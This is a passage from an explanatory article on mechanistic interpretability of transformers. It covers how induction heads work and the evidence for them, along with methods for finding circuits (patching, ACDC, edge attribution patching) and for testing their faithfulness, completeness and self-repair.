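$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the one for V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. If each head handled only a single direction, the score would be the cosine (ignoring its sign) of the angle between the direction $h_1$ writes to and the direction $h_2$ reads from. Random matrices also score above zero, so the researchers subtracted the average score of random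 matrices of the same shape.

The original figure in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" showed only one notable kind of composition, K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads are induction heads. But the figure was wrong because the software used to make it had reordered the factors of the matrix products to save time, which preserves the eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The corrected figure still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, and it also shows some composition that the bug had hidden. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

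Even when computed correctly, the score can miss connections. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that it gives the most weight to the few directions that a head's matrices amplify most. In a two-layer attention-only model where two previous-token heads feed the strongest induction head, they found that the score was high for only one of the two. They propose ignoring the size of the weights and measuring only how much the set of directions one head writes to overlaps with the set another reads from. This overlap, which ranges from 0 to 64 for heads of 64 dimensions, identified both connections.

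The same wiring exists in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and MLPs. Yamagiwa and colleagues found large overlaps between what its previous-token heads write and what the keys of its induction heads read. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked the earlier heads that contribute to an induction head's keys. Previous-token heads appeared in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3.

### An induction head, step by step

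Given the sequence "A B C A" after a special start token, an induction head should predict "B" next. This requires two attention heads in different layers.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The vector at "B" now contains both the current token, "B", and the previous token, "A".

In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from the information about the previous token, so the key at "B" represents "A". The query at the final position represents the current token, which is also "A", so it matches that key and the head attends to "B". The head's OV circuit then copies "B", which raises its logit.

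The scores below are invented, but they show how the head divides its attention. A match scores 8, and the start token always scores 3.

| Token | Previous token, as represented in the key | Score from the final "A" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | 3 | 1% |
| A | (start) | 0 | 0% |
| B | A | 8 | 99% |
| C | B | 0 | 0% |
| A | C | 0 | 0% |

If the last token were "D", which has not appeared before, nothing would match and the start token would get 83% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in their model, where induction heads attend to the start token and do nothing when there is no earlier occurrence.

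The matching happens in the K-composition term, which expands into another table with a row and a column for every token:

$$W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

Each row of the table corresponds to a current token, and each column to the token before the one attended to. The diagonal entries, where these two tokens are the same, must be large for the head to work. The attended token does not affect which entry applies, and matters only when the OV circuit copies it.

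A copying head in a one-layer model can attend from "A" to earlier tokens that often follow "A" in the training text, but it can't identify which token followed "A" earlier in the current text.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 also builds induction heads another way, through Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the current "A" to the previous "A" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This only works in models that add position information to the residual stream, which the two-layer model doesn't do.

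### Evidence from the two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the pattern in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the heads attended to earlier pieces of names such as "Dursley". On repeated random tokens, where the model couldn't rely on familiar phrases, the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repetition.

The weights provide separate evidence. If the explanation is right, the matching table and the OV circuit should both map tokens to themselves, and so have mainly positive eigenvalues. This was true of every induction head in the model. The researchers considered whether the test was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. But a high composition score only means that a product of matrices is large, which doesn't imply that its eigenvalues are positive.

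They also checked whether they could safely ignore virtual attention heads. Removing a component's contribution to see what changes is called ablation, but a virtual head is a term in an equation and has no activation of its own to remove. They got around this by running the model several times:

1. In the first run, they recorded every attention pattern, and kept these patterns fixed in all later runs.
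2. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the stream in its place, so that only the direct path affected the logits.
3. In the third run, they added the outputs saved in the second run. Those heads had received only the token embeddings, so this run included paths through one head but none through two.
4. Further runs allowed longer paths in the same way.

The difference in loss between successive runs shows how much the paths of each length contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little in this model, and of the single heads, those in the second layer mattered most. Because the experiment held the attention patterns fixed, it measures only V-composition. The previous-token head looks unimportant by this measure because the induction heads depend on it through their attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger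 models.

A stricter test showed that the simple account is incomplete. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a similar explanation on another two-layer attention-only model. They replaced internal activations with ones from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the project, the first version of the explanation accounted for only 35% of the performance. A revised version reached 86%, partly by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one. Real induction heads therefore seem to follow the rule but use more context than its simplest version does.

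### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour so that they could look for them in models whose weights they couldn't decode. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raises that token's logit. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They hypothesised that induction heads cause most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

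In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same short period. Predictions also changed as the rule implies. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the model became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

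One-layer models never made this jump. To test whether the missing induction heads were the reason, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This change does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. With it, one-layer models did make the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than they did without it.

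Ablation gave the most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. Removing them from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all in-context learning. Small models with MLPs gave similar results, but Olsson and colleagues considered these only suggestive. In an attention-only model, in-context learning has to be a sum of contributions from heads. With MLPs, some of it can come from interactions between heads and MLP layers, so the effect of removing a head no longer shows how much that head contributes by itself. Olsson and colleagues also could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs.

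"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its largest models and only about 15 snapshots from their training. The evidence for those models is therefore mostly that induction heads formed at around the same time as in-context learning improved. Both changes could have a common cause. For example, the models may have been learning to combine layers in general, which would allow many other mechanisms to form alongside induction heads.

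### What later experiments changed

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, showed that the distinction between the two meanings matters by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads. The output of a function-vector head represents the task, such as naming a country's capital. Inserting that output into a prompt with scrambled examples helps the model do the task.

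Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on such tasks much more than removing induction heads did. Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed only the induction heads that were not among the top 2% of function-vector heads. This reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did in models with over a billion parameters. Induction heads had a larger effect than function-vector heads on the loss difference that Olsson's group had used in most of the models, though the gap shrank as model size increased. The evidence therefore supports the earlier hypothesis better for predicting long texts than for learning from examples.

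Newer architectures show a similar division. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that the damage from removing induction heads kept growing through a 4,096-token text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off. But the study's models that gained layers during training, or reused layers several times, also depended more on induction heads for learning from examples than the ordinary model did.

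Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, and suggested that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how necessary the induction stage is. They trained a billion-parameter model but excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. This model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at continuing repeated random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% for induction-like attention, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

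The model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks whose answers have to come from outside the prompt, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers also removed examples that shared the correct answer, it outscored the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. It also formed function-vector heads. So this kind of learning doesn't require many induction heads to form suddenly, although the few weak ones that remained may have contributed.

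The evidence for induction heads remains strong when the task is to continue a pattern of tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing these heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, and severely hurt that of a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

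Induction heads don't work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but removing the MLP layer next to the strongest head hurt copying about as much as removing the head itself, or more. In the smallest model, copying dropped by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head.

Copying also happens at the level of whole words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of an earlier word and carry over its meaning. When they removed 32 ordinary induction heads from the language model Llama-2-7B, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. When they removed the concept heads instead, it could still copy nonsense but got worse at translating words and finding synonyms.

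### Why this is a good explanation

The induction head's matching table is as large as the one-layer model's tables, but the rule that each token matches itself describes it fairly well. No similarly short rule describes the one-layer model's entries for thousands of pairs such as "Israel" and "nes". Olsson and colleagues stress that the induction rule "applies regardless of what A and B are", whereas a table of memorised word sequences applies only to the words in it.

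This is why the rule implied several results that the researchers had not yet seen: the heads would work on random tokens, one-layer models would need shifted keys, and "Mrs Potter" would become harder to predict. The weights that implement the rule may be simple too. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, changes along only three directions in the space of all the weights accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

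The explanation also carries over from one kind of prompt to another better than most. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used an automatic method to find a circuit for one version of a task, then tested whether it reproduced the model's behaviour on another version. For continuing repeated sequences, each version's circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on the other version in all nine pairs tested, across three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Over all four tasks in the study, this was true of only 43 of 136 pairs.

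The induction rule describes the more flexible heads in large models less completely. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that also helps translate between English, French and German. It attends to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. They describe such heads as following the same rule with "similar" in place of "identical", and Barez and colleagues write that the core principle survives in larger models. But to predict what the translation head will do, we also have to know which words the model treats as similar. The model must have learned and stored that the German "Tempel" corresponds to "temple", and the induction rule doesn't explain how.

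## How are circuits found in full language models?

Researchers mostly find circuits in full language models by experiment, changing something inside the model while it runs and measuring how its output changes. They use experiments because the MLP layers make path expansion difficult and there are far too many paths to inspect.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described the workflow that most of these studies follow. The researcher picks a task, collects prompts that make the model perform it, and chooses a metric for how well the model does. The researcher then decides what counts as a node, which turns the model into a graph of nodes and edges, and runs a long series of experiments to remove as much of the graph as possible without losing the behaviour.

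The best-known task is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that a name should come next, cancels out.

### Patching one sentence

Activation patching needs a second, corrupted prompt in which the model has no reason to prefer "Mary". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change the second "John" to a third name, for example "Sally". Neither earlier name is now repeated, and the model finds them about equally likely. Testing one attention head takes four steps:

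1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and note the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers respond as usual.
4. Compare the two logit differences.

If the difference falls from 3.5 to 2, the head was passing on information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. If it stays at 3.5, the head may be irrelevant, it may do the same necessary work on both prompts, or another head may have compensated for the change.

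A head can influence the answer directly or through later heads, and activation patching measures these effects together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate them. To test whether head A affects the query of a later head B, we run the clean prompt with A's corrupted output, hold all the other heads at their clean values, and record the query that B would get. Then we run the clean prompt again, replace only B's query with the recorded one, and recompute everything after B. The change in the logit difference is the effect of A through B's query. MLP layers between the two heads are recomputed in the first run, so a "direct" effect of A on B can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

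Like the composition scores in the previous section, path patching can test connections through queries, keys and values. Those scores compare only weights, but path patching measures what a connection does on actual prompts.

### The indirect object circuit

On 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 Small's average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. Wang's group used path patching to work backwards from the model's logits, with corrupted prompts that had three unrelated names in place of the original ones.

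They began with the direct path from each head to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and three of them (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer) strongly favoured the right answer. These name mover heads attend from the final "to" to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers passed the vector for a name through a head's OV matrix and then the unembedding, much as the mathematical framework suggests. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

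The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching the paths into their queries turned up four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). Patching the paths into the values of those heads led to others that detect the repetition. The full circuit has seven classes of heads:

| Class | Where it attends | What it does |
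|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by a different route |
| S-inhibition heads | From "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
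| Name mover heads | From "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | Varies | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The signal about the repeated name mostly encodes the name's position. When Wang and colleagues changed the output of the duplicate token and induction heads to indicate a different position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads usually help predict the token they attend to, but here their output indicates a position.

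The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps because lower confidence reduces the loss when the model is wrong. One of them, head 10.7, is the copy-suppressing head L10H7 discussed earlier.

When Wang's group removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The group picked out the eight backup heads with the largest effect and suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, had encouraged this redundancy. Backups are a problem for any method that removes one component at a time, since an important component may look dispensable.

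The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a token position. When the other heads' outputs were set to averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Wang's group did not trace the role of the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but removing all of them except the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore explains how heads route a name that is already in the prompt, but not how the MLP layers help. That gap would be much more serious for a task in which the model must supply a fact that isn't in the prompt.

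### Automating the search

Path patching by hand takes a lot of work, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP layers, input and output. The number is so large because each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, and every earlier component can feed into each of them. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

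1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold *τ*.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a node, replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. Edges that the search has already removed stay corrupted.
4. Measure how far the resulting predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If replacing the edge increases this distance by less than *τ*, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

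One test used the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five component types in the earlier circuit.

The search was less reliable elsewhere. On the indirect object task, it found the negative name movers only when the threshold was very small, and it missed them when it used the logit difference as its metric. These heads work against the right answer, so removing them improves the logit difference and the search discards them. In one experiment, the result also depended on the order in which the search tested the edges. This can happen if two edges have the same effect, because the search removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

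### Estimating the effect of every edge

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed estimating all the effects at once with edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component *u* to a later component *v*, the estimated change in the metric *M* is

$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M$$

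Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient $\nabla_v M$ is the rate at which the metric changes with each entry of *v*'s input, measured on the clean prompt. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes the metric changes linearly with *v*'s input.

Suppose *u* outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.25). The output changes by (−2, 1), so the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.25) = −1.25. Patching this edge should reduce the logit difference by about 1.25. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) on each prompt gives all the outputs, and one backward pass, which is how training computes gradients, gives all the gradients. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates, ignoring their sign.

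EAP recovered the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This was surprising because its estimates of each edge's effect were not very accurate. In a small model, the estimates were typically about twice the measured effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them. But rough estimates can still rank the most important edges near the top, and the hand-found circuits used as the standard were imperfect.

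The approximation fails badly where the metric is flat. For example, an edge might carry a single number, with the logit difference rising by 1 for each unit of that number up to 2.5 and then staying constant. If the clean value is 5 and the corrupted value is 0, patching the edge reduces the logit difference by 2.5. But the slope at the clean value is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, uses the score

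$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}\,(s - s')\right)$$

where *s* and *s′* are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and *m* is the number of steps, usually five. If the number on our edge changes evenly along the way, the five inputs give it the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 × (−5) = −2. That is much closer to −2.5, and more steps would bring it closer still. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, which ordinary EAP can't use. On the clean prompt, the model's divergence from itself is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero too.

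Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on a task where GPT-2 Small must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". EAP's circuits reproduced none of this behaviour until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential edge, from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, that EAP-IG found. On the indirect object task, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits based on real patching soon passed 80%.

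*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient. It treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants, and for a neuron's nonlinearity it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. For our flat edge, this ratio is 2.5/5 = 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 × (−5), which is exactly −2.5. The estimate would be less accurate if the corrupted value weren't zero. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching rose from 0.006 with ordinary gradients to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, and researchers have to choose suitable rules for each kind of model.

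These are the approximate costs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 Small:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | 32,500 | 0 |
| ACDC | Up to 32,500 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 | 5 |
| Relevance patching | 2 | 1 |

The faster methods can produce much larger circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to match ACDC's. Syed and colleagues had suggested a compromise in which EAP discards most edges and ACDC runs on the rest.

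Another approach is to learn the circuit by training a mask while the model's weights stay fixed. The mask switches each component or edge between its clean and corrupted values, and a penalty discourages keeping too many clean. According to Barez and colleagues, such methods usually find sparser circuits than patching or gradients do.

### Which methods lead?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares these methods on several tasks and on models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark calculates how much of the model's logit difference each circuit reproduces, where 1 means all of it, and summarizes these values in two scores. CPR is roughly their average, and higher is better. CMD is roughly their average distance from 1, so lower is better.

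Methods rank differently on CPR and CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark. Combining three versions of EAP with a learned mask gave the highest CPR scores, including 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A method that discards edges whose scores change sign between samples of the data did especially well on CMD, but many methods were nearly tied on that metric. On the same GPT-2 Small task, EAP and EAP-IG both scored 0.03 and the best entries 0.02, while random circuits scored 0.75.

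One entry scored whole paths from the embeddings to the logits, which is close to the original idea of path expansion. It matched the best CMD score in GPT-2 Small but scored 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, not much better than random.

A CPR of 2.43 also means that the circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. A method can achieve this by leaving out components such as the negative name movers, but the resulting circuit explains the model poorly. CMD penalises such overshooting. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD also penalises a method for correctly identifying strong negative components, because the method will include them early.

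Newer methods haven't settled which approach is best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared relevance patching on Llama 3.1 with the benchmark's original methods. Relevance patching had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which accounts for interactions between components, and compared it with another 2026 method, Matryoshka Attribution. On the benchmark's public test data, Matryoshka Attribution was ahead on CPR, mostly through overshooting, and JuntaLearner was ahead on CMD. CMD seems more relevant for explaining what the model does, despite its flaw. For everyday use, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes many of these methods, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

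### What the researcher decides beforehand

Even the most automated of these methods needs a person to choose the task, the contrast between the prompts, the nodes and the cut-off, and each choice affects the circuit.

When researchers choose a task, they usually assume that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested a case where it doesn't by mixing sums with questions about which object is in which box, then running EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B. The resulting circuit reproduced 92% of the model's behaviour on the sums and 70% on the boxes, even though the circuit for sums alone was useless for boxes. Most of the combined circuit's edges came from the separate circuits for the two tasks. A researcher who treated the prompts as one task would have seen a single, apparently successful circuit.

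The contrast between the two prompts determines what a circuit can include. A component that has the same output on both prompts scores zero, however necessary it is. Hanna and colleagues also studied prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", replacing Tirana with another capital, such as Brasilia, in the corrupted version. This contrast picks out components that carry the difference between the two cities towards the answer. Components that only signal that the answer should be a country would tend to drop out of the circuit. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also points out that suitable pairs are much harder to construct for natural text and multi-step behaviour.

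A circuit's level of detail depends on which model components are its nodes. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers combined, but between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons. A circuit that treats each MLP layer as a single node doesn't explain the computation inside it. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers are only about 4% of the heads and MLP layers, but they make up as much as 41% of a circuit.

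Researchers set the cut-off by convention. In ACDC it is the threshold *τ*. When edges are scored, researchers commonly keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces at least 80% of the behaviour on new prompts, though Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85%.

The circuit found also depends on the search method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied EAP-IG and relevance patching to the same tasks, and only 23% of the components in either method's circuit were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

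None of these methods explains what the components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining them still largely requires human analysis, even as the search becomes automatic. ACDC can find the edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover, but Wang's group needed further experiments to discover that the signal was mostly about the position of a repeated name.

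## How are proposed circuits tested, and how well do they hold up?

A search method produces a circuit for almost any set of prompts, so a circuit needs further evidence before it counts as an explanation. Researchers get most of this evidence by disabling parts of the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the circuit implies. Induction heads do fairly well on these tests, but many circuits in full language models pass some and fail others.

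### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when we ablate everything outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues use the common formula

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is a metric such as the logit difference, *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Subtracting *m*(∅) removes any preference for the right answer that doesn't depend on the circuit.

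If the full model's logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than its logit for "John", and still 0.5 higher when we ablate everything, the denominator is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.

| What we leave intact | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 3.5 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Circuit B | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Circuit C | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Circuit B scores above 1 because it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, which might happen when a circuit leaves out the negative name movers. It matches the model no more closely than circuit A does. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a real example. A circuit of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer, and an extended circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model.

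A score near 1 is still good evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) notes that circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, so the test corrupts most of the model. If the model still gives the right answer, the uncorrupted edges must carry enough information to produce it.

### What the score depends on

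The score depends on what replaces the ablated values. Common choices are zero, the component's average over a set of prompts, and its value on another prompt, which is called resampling. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* recommends resampling. Zero, or an average that no single prompt produces, can disrupt later layers simply because it is unusual. A resampled value is one the component produces on a real prompt, but it is unrelated to the right answer for the current prompt.

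Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They also retested the indirect object circuit, which had scored 87% when its discoverers replaced the outputs of other heads with averages. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and the median was well over 100% when they also used the token positions that the circuit specifies. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of averages or ignored the circuit's token positions.

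A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. But if we first calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on any prompt. For the indirect object circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts.

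The choice of ablation can also determine which circuit is correct. Miller's group studied a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so they knew how it worked. At each position, it computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions to an attention head. Positions are the same for every prompt, so resampling the edge's value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero removes the positions, and the model fails. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. Similarly, zero ablation tests whether an indirect object circuit can predict that a name should come next, but replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences does not, because the averages preserve that information.

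### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit may still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, either of which can produce the right answer alone. *C*₁ is perfectly faithful, but explaining only *C*₁ leaves out half of what the model uses.

They therefore proposed a second criterion, completeness. If we remove the same set of components *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M*, the two should still behave alike:

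$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Here *F* is the average logit difference. If the proposed circuit is *C*₁ and we remove all of *C*₁ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty but the model still works through *C*₂. *F* therefore differs greatly between the two, which shows that the proposed circuit left out *C*₂.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. When Wang's group removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the indirect object circuit and the full model, the two still performed similarly. But when the group built up subsets one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning, but they show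 that the circuit is incomplete by the group's own criterion.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was more faithful than the full circuit but much less complete. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. The difference in completeness appeared when random subsets of components were removed.

Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing superfluous. Testing this by removing one component at a time would be misleading, because a circuit that contains both *C*₁ and *C*₂ keeps working without any single part. The criterion asks only that each component *v* make a difference once some other set *K* is gone:

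$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right| \text{ is large for some } K$$

If *K* is *C*₂, every part of *C*₁ becomes essential. In the indirect object circuit, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some choice of *K*, but some heads contributed little.

### Necessity and self-repair

To test whether a circuit is necessary, we remove it from the full model and see whether the model fails. Removing any large set of components does some damage, so a fair test compares the circuit with a random set of the same size and type.

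Language models often compensate for such damage. In self-repair, later components change their output when an earlier one is missing and partly restore the answer. The backup name movers were the first known example. The invented numbers below show how three heads might contribute to the logit difference:

| Head | Normal contribution | Contribution without the name mover |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3.0 | 0 |
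| Backup head | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Suppressing head | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The name mover contributes 3.0, but removing it reduces the total by only 0.9 because changes in the other two heads offset the other 2.1. *Copy Suppression* measures each head's share of this offset by dividing its change by the total change, which here gives the backup head a third and the suppressing head two thirds. The suppressing head needs no special backup function to do this, because it lowers the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted and so has less to suppress when they stop promoting it.

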